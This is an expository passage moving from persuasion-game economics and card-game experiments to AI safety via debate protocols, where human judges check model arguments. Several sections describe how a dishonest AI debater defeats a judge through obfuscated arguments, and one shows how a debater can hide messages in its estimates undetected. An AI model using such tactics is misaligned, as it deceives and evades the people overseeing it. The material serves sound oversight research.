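Suppose the firm wants to hire the programmer only if her skills add up to at least 1. An applicant with 0.6 in maths and 0.3 in coding falls short, so the firm rejects her if she makes a truthful request. If she asks for even odds instead, the firm believes her total is 1.2 after a maths test and hires her. After a coding test, it believes her total is 0.6 and rejects her, but it would also have rejected her at her true total of 0.9, so the lower estimate doesn't hurt her. When her salary depended on the total,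 the lower estimate cancelled out the gain from the higher one.

If a higher value on any aspect never hurts the speaker, full learning with a yes-or-no verdict is possible only if every accept state contains an aspect that would justify acceptance even if all the others were zero. The employer who wants at least one good record meets this condition, but he makes no mistakes anyway. If the condition fails and there are two aspects, some accept state becomes a reject state when either aspect is set to zero. Those three states form an L, so any rule makes mistakes. Ball and Gao likewise note that their buyer, who can only buy or not buy, fails the condition for full learning.

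The firm could restore the applicant's honesty by hiring her with probability (x + y)/2, which rises steadily with her total. It would then learn both skills exactly, but to keep applicants honest it would have to follow this rule even when that meant hiring some who it knew were too weak and rejecting some who it knew were strong enough. Its mistake probability would be 1/3. With the earlier threshold of 2/3, the firm learns much less about each applicant, but its mistake probability is only 1/6.

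### Paying for accuracy

The difficulty with the product comes from the speaker wanting to make a good impression when the listener cannot change what that impression is worth to her. Azar and Micali (2018), in *Computational principal-agent problems*, consider a principal who can choose the rewards. He wants to know the value of a function of n inputs, and he hires an agent who can learn the inputs more easily than he can. For example, an information company might calculate a statistic from its database for a customer who can check only one record. The company cares only about how much it gets paid, not whether the statistic is high or low.

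A simple version of Azar and Micali's method works for an average. The agent reports a number r, and the principal checks one input at random and pays 1 minus the squared difference between r and that input. If the inputs are 0.6 and 0.3, reporting the true average of 0.45 earns the agent 0.9775 whichever input the principal checks. A report of 0.6 earns 1 if he checks the first input and 0.91 if he checks the second, or 0.955 on average. The true average always gives the agent the highest expected payment. Azar and Micali use a related payment formula to obtain the exact value of any sum in which each term is bounded and depends on a single input. The principal can scale up the payments to make learning the inputs worthwhile for the agent.

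This method cannot handle a product, even if the principal checks every input but one. Suppose each input is either 1 or −1. The product is 1 when the number of negative inputs is even, so this is the earlier problem of whether the number of good aspects is even. Changing one input reverses the right answer, but the principal sees no difference unless he checks that input. So for each answer, the average reward over the states where it is right equals the average over the states where it is wrong, which means the right answer cannot be rewarded more than the wrong one in every state.

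A second question solves the problem, at least approximately. With two inputs,

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4.

The agent first reports the product. The principal then chooses either the sum or the difference at random, asks the agent for its value, and checks one of the two inputs. He rewards the second answer based on the check, and the first answer based on the second. The agent may be tempted to distort the second answer to make the first look better, so the principal rewards accuracy in the second much more heavily. This makes any distortion as small as he likes, but does not remove it.

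Azar and Micali prove that two rounds and one check are enough to approximate any continuous function in this way. Their proof uses Andrey Kolmogorov's theorem that every such function can be broken down into sums of functions of one variable.

Their principal can learn a product, while Carroll and Egorov's firm cannot, because the principal pays for accurate answers rather than impressive ones. The listener in a persuasion problem has no separate payment to offer. He can reward the speaker only by accepting, and whether to accept is the decision he is trying to get right.

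## How people play the one-check game

Glazer and Rubinstein assume that the speaker always finds the claim or evidence that serves her best, and that the listener correctly works out what it implies. Burdea and colleagues tested how well people do this by having students at the University of Nottingham play versions of both models with cards, for money.

In each round the speaker receives a blue card and an orange card, each equally likely to have any whole number from 1 to 9. Her hand is good if the numbers add up to at least 11. She tells the listener what number is on each card, truthfully or not, and he sees one card before he accepts or rejects. In the *checking treatment* he picks the card after hearing her claim, and in the *showing treatment* she picks it. She earns a point whenever he accepts. He earns a point for accepting a good hand or rejecting a bad one, so his average payoff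 is one minus his mistake probability. The game comes from a website run by Glazer and Rubinstein, where people try to persuade a computer that follows a rule they aren't told.

Each of the two treatments had 96 participants. They kept the same role for 30 rounds, played each round with a randomly chosen partner, and saw both cards at the end of every round. The researchers dealt the same 1,440 hands in both treatments, so luck with the cards cannot explain any difference between them. Another 348 participants played variants in which the listener saw no card, a total of 9 was enough, or both.

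### The best possible payoff

Of the 81 possible hands, 36 are good and 45 are bad, so a listener who rejects everyone earns 45/81, or about 0.556. He can do better by accepting only when he sees a card that reaches some threshold. If speakers make sure that he sees their higher card, the number of hands he misjudges depends on the threshold as follows:

| Lowest card he accepts | Bad hands accepted | Good hands rejected | Total mistakes | Payoff |
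|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0.753 |
| 7 | 12 | 3 | 15 | 0.815 |
| 8 | 6 | 10 | 16 | 0.802 |
| 9 | 2 | 21 | 23 | 0.716 |

With a threshold of 7, the listener wrongly accepts hands such as 7 and 3 or 9 and 1, and wrongly rejects a pair of sixes and the two hands with a 5 and a 6. Burdea and colleagues found 15 Ls, no two of which share a state, so the listener makes at least 15 mistakes under any rule of either kind against speakers who play to win. So in theory, the listener's best payoff is the same whoever picks the card.

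The participants could not commit to a rule, but the threshold of 7 is credible in both treatments. In the checking treatment, a speaker can use her claim just to show the listener which card to check. She calls her higher card a 9 and her lower card a 1, and the listener checks the card she called a 9 without believing the number.

Both games have many other equilibria, and some are worse for the listener. In the checking treatment he can always ignore the claim, look at either card and accept a 6 or more, so no equilibrium gives him less than 61/81, or 0.753. He has no such guarantee in the showing treatment. In one equilibrium, speakers with good hands show their lower card and speakers with bad hands show their higher one. Any card the listener sees then probably comes from a bad hand, so he rejects everyone and earns only 0.556. No speaker can gain by showing the other card, because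 the listener would reject that too.

If the listener also relies on what the speaker claims, speakers must spread their lies across different claims. Suppose everyone with a 7 and a card below 4 claimed to have a 7 and a 4. Only one in four of the hands behind that claim would be good, so a listener who had verified the 7 should still reject. In an equilibrium that Burdea and colleagues construct, a speaker with 7 and 3 claims 7 and 6, one with 7 and 2 claims 7 and 5, and one with 7 and 1 claims 7 and 4. Some speakers with no high card must also tell particular lies that gain them nothing. Strangers seem unlikely to settle on such a pattern.

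### What speakers and listeners did

Speakers reported fewer than 20 percent of their bad hands truthfully in either treatment, compared with 85 percent of good hands in the showing treatment and 92 percent in the checking treatment. A speaker with a bad hand that included a 7 or higher usually told the truth about that card and exaggerated the other. She did so 79 percent of the time when she would pick the card to be verified and 61 percent of the time when the listener would.

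Many lies were only as big as they needed to be. Speakers claimed a total of exactly 11 for 42 percent of bad hands in the checking treatment and 35 percent in the showing treatment, but for only 22 percent when the listener would see no card. Evidence limits the lies a speaker can plausibly tell. If she plans to show a 6, she would look suspicious if she claimed that her hidden card was higher, so she can only say that it is a 5 or a 6.

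The treatments differed most in which card the listener saw. In the showing treatment, speakers who claimed a good hand and had two different cards revealed the higher one 96 percent of the time. In the checking treatment, listeners who heard two different claims checked the card claimed to be higher only 65 percent of the time, and none did so in every round. When a hand contained a 7 or higher, the listener saw such a card 97 percent of the time in the showing treatment and 66 percent in the checking treatment.

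Listeners also used the card differently in the two treatments. In the showing treatment, they judged it mainly by its value, though not strictly enough. When a speaker claimed a good hand and showed a six, they accepted more than 40 percent of the time, although most of those hands were bad. In the checking treatment, they mainly looked at whether the card matched the claim. They caught a lie in 30 percent of claims of a good hand and rejected 95 percent of those speakers. When the card matched, they usually accepted, even if it was low.

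This leniency hurt them less than it might seem to. A low card in the showing treatment is almost certainly the speaker's better card, but in the checking treatment it may be her worse one. Even when the card a listener checked was as low as 3, the hand was good about half the time.

Burdea and colleagues suggest that speakers and listeners have different goals when they pick the card. A speaker wants to persuade, so her best card is the obvious choice, while a listener wants to catch liars, and checking unpredictably seems a sensible way to do that.

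### Similar payoffs from different mistakes

Listeners earned an average of 0.767 in the showing treatment and 0.782 in the checking treatment, but Burdea and colleagues found that the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.641). When listeners saw no card, they earned far less (0.52), slightly below what they would have earned by rejecting everyone.

The table below shows the numbers of mistakes implied by the acceptance rates for each kind of hand. The last column shows the mistakes listeners would have made if they had accepted exactly the hands containing a 7 or higher.

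| Hand | Number dealt | Mistakes, showing | Mistakes, checking | Mistakes, threshold of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, no card above 6 | 591 | 82 | 135 | 0 |
| Good, no card above 6 | 51 | 29 | 16 | 51 |
| Bad, with a 7 or higher | 218 | 148 | 96 | 218 |
| Good, with a 7 or higher | 580 | 76 | 67 | 0 |
| Total | 1,440 | 335 | 314 | 269 |

Choosing which card to check helped listeners against speakers who had one high card and one very low one, because the listeners sometimes checked the low card and exposed the lie. It hurt them against speakers with two mediocre cards, who could persuade a listener who happened to check the card they had reported truthfully. These effects nearly cancelled out, leaving a difference of 21 mistakes in 1,440 hands.

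Each treatment had only eight separate groups of participants, so the test could easily have missed a small advantage. When a total of 9 was enough, listeners again earned slightly more by choosing the card themselves (0.87 against 0.83), but this difference was not significant either.

The result is also weak evidence on whether random checking is valuable in general, because a fixed rule is already optimal for these cards. A more informative test would use a problem in which random checking outperforms a fixed rule, like that of the judge who wants to know whether two witnesses disagree. Burdea and colleagues caution that a listener who gives up control might do worse where claims and evidence are more complex. Their participants were students who, unlike an employer reading a long application, knew the exact odds and had only two aspects to think about.

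### The rules that would have worked best

The researchers recorded every claim and every card, so they could calculate what a listener would have earned against these speakers with any rule. In the showing treatment, the best possible response to each combination of shown card and claim would have earned 0.827. Accepting whenever the speaker showed a 7 or higher would have earned 0.810. Accepting only when the speaker both showed a 7 or higher and claimed a good hand would have earned 0.822, or 99.4 percent of the maximum.

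The table below gives the same calculation for the checking treatment. Its last column shows the expected payoff if every speaker knew the rule and made the best possible claim against it.

| Listener's rule | Against the actual speakers | Against speakers who fully exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Reject everyone | 0.562 | 0.556 |
| Check a random card and accept a 6 or higher | 0.752 | 0.753 |
| Fair random rule | 0.792 | 0.728 |
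| Fair random rule, but require a claimed total of at least 12 | 0.820 | 0.698 |
| Check the higher claim and accept a 7 or higher | 0.817 | 0.815 |
| Check the higher claim and accept if it is true and the claimed hand is good | 0.831 | 0.753 |
| The same, but also require a 7 or higher | 0.848 | 0.815 |

A listener using the rule in the last row would have earned 99.4 percent of 0.853, the payoff from the best response to each claim. The rule is also one of Glazer and Rubinstein's optimal rules, so even if speakers learned to exploit it, the listener's payoff would fall only to 0.815.

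Some of the other rules work well only if speakers don't know about them. Requiring a claimed total of 12 works well against people who exaggerate only as far as 11. If speakers knew about the requirement, those with bad hands would claim 12, and those whose cards really added up to 11 would have to lie too. The payoff would fall from 0.820 to 0.698, below that of the ordinary fair random rule.

The two rules that require a 7 differ only in whether the listener considers what the speaker says about her hand. This makes no difference against speakers who always play to win, because anyone with a 7 or higher would claim a good hand and report her high card correctly. But in the checking treatment, speakers who had a bad hand with a 7 or higher admitted it was bad 19 percent of the time, or in about 42 hands. A listener who looked only at the card would have accepted most of these. Rejecting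 them all would raise his average payoff by up to 0.03, about the whole difference between the two rules.

The listener loses almost nothing by believing a speaker who admits to a bad hand. Speakers in the checking treatment reported a bad hand 198 times, and only one of those hands was good. A speaker with a good hand has no reason to deny it, and one with a bad hand gains nothing if the listener ignores her admission.

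Confessions are also why the listener can earn more than the theoretical maximum of 0.815. The L-principle assumes that an undeserving speaker will imitate a deserving one whenever she can, but some people choose not to. The listener's advantage might shrink with experience. Over the 30 rounds, speakers with a bad hand and one high card became more likely to exaggerate only the lower card, the lie that works best against a listener who checks the higher claim.

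### When a good lie is hard to find

Some undeserving speakers are willing to lie but cannot think of a lie that works. Glazer and Rubinstein (2012), in *A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents*, studied a listener who can verify nothing. He announces conditions that the speaker's answers must satisfy, and she may answer however she likes. If she could always find answers that pass, the conditions would be useless. Their model instead assumes that she starts from the truth and changes an answer only when one of the conditions requires it.

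The participants in an online experiment came from more than 30 countries and had taken a course in game theory. They first said whether they usually went to bed before or after midnight, whether they preferred cheesecake or chocolate cake, and whether they were born on an odd or even day of the month. They then imagined that they wanted to enter a lottery that would admit only people whose answers obeyed six rules, though the organisers could not verify the answers. Only two of the eight combinations of answers passed.

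Under one rule, for example, anyone who went to bed before midnight and was born on an even day had to prefer cheesecake. Someone who met both conditions but preferred chocolate cake therefore learned from the rule to lie and say they preferred cheesecake. For other people, changing the answer that broke a rule produced another combination that failed.

| First set of answers | Participants | Gave answers that passed | Median time if successful |
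|---|---|---|---|
| Already passed | 104 | 80% | 125 seconds |
| Failed, but a rule pointed to answers that passed | 180 | 54% | 157 seconds |
| Failed, and no rule pointed to answers that passed | 261 | 36% | 317 seconds |

The listener would learn no facts here, but his rules would still admit some people much more often than others. Of the participants who passed with the help of a rule, 68 percent gave the answers it pointed to. The test is weaker than one with real stakes, since participants only imagined wanting to enter. Some may have preferred to be honest, and about a third of the last group repeated their original answers. But successful participants in that group needed extra time, which suggests that finding the lie was hard in itself. In the card game, a speaker can lie just by typing a higher number, so the difficulty of lying helps the listener much less.

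### How sceptical listeners are of chosen evidence

Other experiments let the speaker choose the evidence and vary something else. In *An experimental investigation of persuasion through selective disclosure of evidence*, for example, Degan, Li and Xie (2023) varied whether the persuader had private information and whether the persuader was a human or a robot. Farina and colleagues reviewed related experiments in 2026 and described only the card game as varying who controls the check.

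Their own experiment varied how much evidence the speaker had to choose from. The speaker knew a number that the listener had to guess, and she wanted his guess to be as high as possible. She could show him noisy signals about the number, up to a limit of one or three. The pool she chose from contained 10 signals, 50 signals, or no more than the limit. The listener knew the size of the pool.

Most speakers showed their most favourable signals, as the theory predicts. Listeners trusted a given signal less when it came from a larger pool, but they still did not discount it enough, and their guesses were too high in every treatment. Their errors were similar in size whether the speaker had hidden unfavourable signals or picked favourable ones from a large pool. Listeners in the card game likewise accepted too many of the sixes that speakers showed them.

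A minority of speakers, whom Farina and colleagues call *deception averse*, showed their best signals when the number was high but withheld them when it was low. Like the card players who confessed, they chose not to mislead the listener and so gave him more information than the theory predicts.

Listeners also have trouble interpreting what a speaker leaves out. In the experiment in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, speakers disclosed more unfavourable information when they could reveal two attributes instead of one. They expected listeners to be suspicious of anything they withheld, especially if they disclosed only one of the two. The listeners did not become more sceptical, so a speaker who revealed only her better attribute would have met less suspicion than she expected.

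## Debates in which the judge checks one disputed step

So far the listener has faced a single informed party who always wants acceptance. If a second informed party wants the opposite verdict, the listener can let that party choose what he checks. AI safety researchers study this arrangement because they expect AI models to do work that people cannot fully check.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training models to debate each other. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge who knows less than either model decides which one gave the most true and useful information. One model's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the hypothesis that lying in such a debate is harder than refuting a lie.

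One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are really six. Bob can expose her in four steps:

1. Alice has to say how many primes are in each half of the range. She says four from 1 to 8, which is right, and three from 9 to 16, which is one too many.
2. Bob disputes the range from 9 to 16. Alice says it has one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16.
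3. Bob disputes the range from 13 to 16. Alice says that 13 and 14 include one prime, and so do 15 and 16.
4. Bob disputes the last pair. Alice has to name the prime and chooses 15, and the judge works out that 15 is 3 × 5.

The judge only has to add small numbers and test one number for primality. Each step halves the range, so a debate about the primes up to a trillion would take about 40 steps.

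Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, such debates can settle any problem in *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. A judge without debaters can settle only problems that he can solve himself. With one model to propose solutions, he can also settle problems whose solutions he can check. Each further turn lets him settle more problems, because Alice then needs a statement that she can still defend after any reply Bob might make.

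The theorem puts no limit on the debaters' computing power. In the prime example, Bob has to know the correct count for every range Alice mentions.

### One gate in a circuit

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues introduced *cross-examination* after running debates between people about physics puzzles. Dishonest debaters often made an ambiguous claim and later chose whichever meaning suited them. Cross-examination lets a debater question separate copies of the opponent that cannot communicate with each other, so a dishonest debater must settle every detail in advance or risk giving inconsistent answers. In theory, this extends the class of problems that debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions take exponentially long to check.

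*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a debate procedure that uses cross-examination. Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that step.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) applies the procedure to a circuit, in which each gate combines two bits into one. An AND gate gives 1 if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate gives 1 if at least one input is 1. In the majority-of-three example, a good record is 1 and a bad record is 0. Four gates are enough, and the last one gives 1 if the applicant has at least two good records. Alice argues that the answer is 0, and Bob argues that it is 1.

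1. Alice writes down a value for every gate.
2. Bob points to one gate.
3. The judge reads which gate Bob chose, the value Alice wrote for it, and the gate's two inputs. If an input is one of the applicant's records, he reads the record itself.
4. Bob wins if Alice's value does not follow from the two inputs. He also wins if he pointed to the last gate and Alice wrote 1 there. Otherwise Alice wins.

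Suppose the first and third records are good and the second is bad. The correct answer is 1, so Alice has to lie at some step. The table shows three ways she could do it, with the false step in bold.

| Gate | What it computes | Correct value | Lie at gate 2 | Lie at gate 3 | Lie at gate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Record 1 AND record 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Record 1 OR record 2 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 |
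| 3 | Record 3 AND gate 2 | 1 | 0 | **0** | 1 |
| 4 | Gate 1 OR gate 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

If Alice lies at gate 2, her values for gates 3 and 4 are also wrong, but they follow correctly from the values before them. Bob would lose if he pointed to gate 4, because the judge would see two zeros going into an OR gate and a zero coming out. He has to point to gate 2, where the judge sees that one of the two records is good and Alice's value should have been 1.

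The honest side can always win, whatever the circuit:

- If the correct answer is 0, Alice writes the correct value for every gate. Each value follows from its inputs and the last one is 0, so Bob loses wherever he points.
- If the correct answer is 1 and Alice writes 1 for the last gate, Bob points to it and wins. If she writes 0, at least one of her values is wrong. Bob goes through the gates in the order of the computation and points to the first wrong one. Its inputs are correct, so the wrong value cannot follow from them.

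### How many bits the judge reads

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no problem as the smallest number of bits a judge has to read in a debate that the honest side can always win. The count includes bits of both the input and the debate.

Cross-examination gives an upper limit. The judge needs log₂(size) bits to read which gate Bob chose, where size is the number of gates, and three more for the gate's value and its two inputs:

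debate query complexity ≤ log₂(size) + 3.

With 2²⁰ gates, or about a million, the judge reads 23 bits, 20 of which only specify where to look. For a circuit a thousand times larger, he reads about ten more bits. The method is wasteful for very small problems. In the four-gate example, the judge reads five bits, although he could have read all three records himself.

The number of bits the judge must read also has a lower limit. A judge who reads ℓ bits can choose each one based on those before it, so he has one possible place to look first, at most two second, at most four third and so on, for a total of fewer than 2^ℓ. If the correct answer can depend on any of n input bits, all n must be among those places, so ℓ must be greater than log₂ n. For a million-bit input, he needs at least 20 bits. The paper's conclusion gives "around 20" as the number he needs for an input of this size regardless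 of the problem, but the upper limit depends on the circuit and is 43 for one with a trillion gates.

The paper's main theorem is that a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to log n can settle exactly the problems in *PSPACE/poly*. This class extends PSPACE by letting the computer also use an advice string of polynomial length, which depends on the input's length but not its content.

The proof that every problem in the class needs so few bits starts with an ordinary debate and a judge who would have to read all of it and do a long calculation to reach his verdict. Alice writes out this calculation for him, and Bob points to a step in it. If the calculation takes n³ gates, the judge reads 3 log₂ n + 3 bits. Conversely, a judge who reads only a·log₂ n bits, for some constant a, can look at no more than nᵃ places. The debaters can skip every round he would never look at, and his whole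 procedure fits in a table of polynomial size, which serves as the advice.

A judge who chooses at random what to read gains little. Even if he may err up to a third of the time, he still needs at least log₂ n − 3 bits, or 17 instead of 20 for a million-bit input. To prove this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues pair two inputs for each input bit, which differ only in that bit and have opposite correct answers. The same debate can take place on both inputs if each debater argues as they would on the input where they are right. The judge can then tell the inputs apart only by reading the bit that differs. If he reads fewer than log₂ n − 3 bits, any fixed reading plan can reach fewer than n/8 places, so for at least 7/8 of the bits he gets one of the two inputs wrong. His average error is therefore at least 7/16, which exceeds the allowed third, and choosing randomly among such plans does not lower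 it.

Random checking helped the listener in the checking model because nobody could tell him where the lie was, whereas here Bob can.

### Steps that need human judgement

Most work that people would want to check this way includes steps that are matters of opinion. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras give the example of a researcher asking whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice reviews the published studies and leaves out one that she considers flawed. She must state the probability that a person would agree with her, say 3/4. If Bob objects, the judge puts the question to human raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 3/4.

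Small errors in such estimates can add up over a long computation. The 2023 protocol therefore works only if changing each judgement's probability by up to a given amount changes the probability of the final answer by at most K times that amount. The number of human judgements then depends on K but not on the length of the computation. With K = 1, the protocol in the proof still requires millions of judgements of the one disputed step.

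The judge also has to allow a margin of error, which is 1/600 when K = 1. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that Alice can use this margin to convey information unrelated to the question. She might raise her estimates slightly to signal one hidden message and lower them slightly to signal another. Each estimate reveals very little, but the total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, and she still wins the debate with a correct answer. Holland and colleagues suggest having the cross-examiner also look for deviations that persist over several rounds, which limits this hidden signalling but doesn't eliminate it.

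### When nobody can find the flaw

All these results assume that Bob can find the mistake. In a circuit, he can find it by repeating Alice's computation, which takes him about as much work as it took her. The 2023 protocol therefore works for debaters with limited computing power, provided that Alice writes out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge.

Alice often cannot produce a version of her computation that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this version may be far too long to write out, even when the model's own version is short. The debaters then have to use the method from the prime-counting example, in which Alice divides her claim into parts and explains only the part that Bob disputes. Bob has to choose that part before seeing the details.

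In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe how a dishonest debater can exploit a judge who checks only one disputed step. One of their examples uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but finding its factors is far harder. Suppose Alice argues that it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above X. Bob knows that one of these claims must be false, but he would have to find a factor to know which. If he guesses, Alice divides the disputed range again, and he faces the same problem.

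In an *obfuscated argument*, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step is at fault. If one of 1,000 steps is false, Bob has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing which one. To the judge, the debate looks almost the same as one in which Alice is honest and Bob falsely claims that there is a mistake, because almost any step the judge checks will be correct in either case. If the judge sides with Alice whenever Bob cannot show him the mistake, she can win with obfuscated arguments, but if he sides with Bob, she loses even when her long argument is sound.

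The problem of obfuscated arguments first appeared in debates between people. Barnes and Christiano believe they could construct such arguments for every physics question they were studying. In their method, the debater chooses a sub-claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50 percent likely to be true if the answer is wrong, then argues that the sub-claim implies the answer. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to support almost any conclusion.

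They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would be likely to find a flaw when the conclusion is wrong. This holds if the argument is short, or if many steps would have to be wrong for the conclusion to fail.

### Estimating instead of pointing

*Prover-estimator debate*, which first appeared in 2025, no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. In the protocol that Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe, he only has to say how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true:

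1. Alice answers the main question, and Bob gives his probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice divides the question into a few sub-claims, and Bob gives probabilities for every combination of true and false among them.
3. Alice picks one sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat the process with that sub-claim until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

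Alice earns points when Bob's estimate is wrong in the direction she named. In every round before the last, the protocol measures his error by comparing his estimate for a claim with what his estimates for its parts imply. In the last round, it compares his estimate with the human verdict.

Suppose Alice offers an obfuscated argument that needs all 100 of its sub-claims to be true, and exactly one is false. Bob can say that one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. He then gives the main claim a probability of 0 and each sub-claim a probability of 99 percent. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so she will almost certainly pick a true sub-claim and gain almost nothing, because Bob's estimate for it is off by only 1 percentage point.

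However, a dishonest Bob could give the same estimates when all 100 sub-claims are true, and an honest Alice would gain just as little. The protocol therefore works for an honest Alice only if her argument is *ρ-stable*, meaning that if each sub-claim's truth value changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. An argument that needs all 100 of its sub-claims has ρ = 100. If the conclusion needs a simple majority and two thirds of the sub-claims are true, ρ is about 4.

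Alice also has to know whether each sub-claim that might come up is true. If she can't find a stable argument for a true conclusion, she loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish her argument from an obfuscated one.

The guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds only on average over many questions, so Bob may still lose on some of them. His strategy also has to fit the particular Alice he faces, so training must let him adapt to her. The proof's bound on his computation grows about eightfold with each additional sub-claim, so Alice has to divide each question into only a few parts. Three of the authors found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the main theorem.

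### Rejecting arguments that are too sensitive

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice divides her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob then either shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, and she loses at once, or picks a random sub-claim for the next round. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the last sub-claim.

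Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 published papers on a subject are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If she is wrong about the overall claim, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 are false. Even if Bob doesn't know which ones, he can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least about a 26 percent chance of picking a false one. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single false one would be enough to overturn it, and his chance could be as low as 2 percent.

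| Papers Alice says support the claim | Fewest that must be false if she is wrong | Bob's lowest chance of picking a false one | Sensitivity ρ | Tries needed for a 99 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 | 228 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 | 16 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 | 10 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 | 7 |

The debaters agree on a limit for ρ in advance. With a limit of 4, Bob would win immediately against the argument from 50 papers, even if it were correct. A higher limit would let Alice make more delicate arguments, but Bob would need more tries to catch her lying.

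In general, sub-claims may differ in importance, and Bob should check the important ones more often. He gives each sub-claim a weight, making the sum of the weights as small as possible while ensuring that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. This smallest sum, ρ, is called the *fractional block sensitivity* and can be found by solving a linear programme. Bob picks each sub-claim with a probability equal to its weight divided by ρ, so if there are errors that would overturn the conclusion, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one.

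For example, suppose a conclusion requires that a key experiment is sound and that at least two of three smaller studies agree with it. Alice says all four sub-claims are true. A flaw in the experiment would be enough to overturn the conclusion, so the experiment gets a weight of 1. Overturning it through the studies would take two that disagree, so each study gets a weight of 1/2. The weights sum to 2.5, so Bob should pick the experiment 40 percent of the time and each study 20 percent of the time. If Alice is lying about the conclusion, he has at least a 40 percent chance of picking a false sub-claim. If he picked all four equally often, his chance would be only 25 percent when the sub-claim about the experiment was the only false one.

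When Bob picks a false sub-claim, Alice has to defend it in the next round, and the same reasoning applies. After d rounds, his probability of catching her is at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, this bound is 1 in 64, so about 300 debates give him a 99 percent chance of catching her at least once. If each claim has 99 parts, checking everything would require judging almost a million sub-claims.

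An honest Alice always wins if she can find an argument within the limit and knows the answers to its sub-claims. Honesty is therefore a *dominant strategy* for both debaters, meaning it is best whatever the other does. The protocol's guarantee also holds for every question, while that of prover-estimator debate holds only on average.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if the debaters and the judge can learn about human judgement only by asking for it or predicting it one question at a time. Suppose every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and no two of the final sub-claims ask the same question. Then Bob and the judge together need at least ρᵈ/3 such answers to reach the correct verdict two thirds of the time. However they spread fewer answers over the final sub-claims, they would probably miss some set of errors that overturns the conclusion.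 To do better, they would need to know something about how people reach their judgements, such as a pattern connecting the answers to different questions.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, question whether a judge needs a second debater, objecting that debate assumes two models of equal ability, one of which is truthful. They show that a judge can verify a single model's work if the final answer would not change if a small share ε of the human judgements behind it were wrong. The judge spot-checks a number of judgements roughly proportional to 1/ε. Li and colleagues point out that computations this robust also have low sensitivity, at most about 1/ε. If the answer depends on every judgement being right, a judge with a single model has to check them all.

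## What one-fact persuasion rules imply for debate judges

In the checking model, the listener makes mistakes because he does not know which part of the speaker's claim is false. An informed opponent could tell him. The following derivation, which is not one of Glazer and Rubinstein's results, extends their model by adding an opponent who knows the state and always wants the listener to reject.

1. The speaker reports the value of every aspect.
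2. The opponent names one aspect.
3. The listener checks that aspect. He accepts if the report as a whole would justify acceptance and the checked aspect is as reported. Otherwise he rejects.

In an accept state, the speaker tells the truth and wins, whichever aspect the opponent names. In a reject state, the true report would not justify acceptance, so any favourable report must be wrong about at least one aspect. The opponent names that aspect, and the listener discovers the lie. The mistake probability is therefore zero for any number of aspects, any accept set and any probabilities of the states.

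The L-principle no longer applies because its proof assumes that two speakers who make the same claim face the same chance of each check. Here the check also depends on the true state. If one undeserving speaker lies about the first aspect and another lies about the second, the opponent names a different aspect in each case.

In the majority-of-three example, an employer wants to hire an applicant with at least two good records but can check only one. The third and fourth rows below add a rival for the job who knows her records:

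| What the applicant says first | Who picks the record to check | Mistake probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The applicant | 1/4 |
| Names two good jobs | The employer, at random from those two | 3/16 |
| Reports all three records | The rival | 0 |
| Nothing | The rival | 1/4 |

In the last row, the rival shows the employer whichever record looks worst. This is the showing model with good and bad swapped, so the employer does no better than when the applicant picks the record. The rival helps the employer only if the applicant has first made a claim that could be false.

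### How much the speaker must report

The applicant does not have to describe all three jobs. If she names two as good, the rival can point to any that isn't, and the mistake probability is again zero. If she names only one, the mistake probability is still 3/8, because an applicant with only one good record can make that claim truthfully. A speaker has to claim enough to justify accepting her request if everything she claims is true.

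A claim can look complete and still leave out what matters. Li and colleagues mention an AI research agent that calculates hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then analyses the most surprising one. If no real effects exist and the agent runs 100 independent tests, each with a 5 percent chance of a false positive, it has a 99.4 percent chance of finding at least one false positive. Every step in its account of the test it reports could be true, so an opponent would have nothing false to point to. The judge should also require the agent to list all the tests it ran, so that the opponent can challenge the list.

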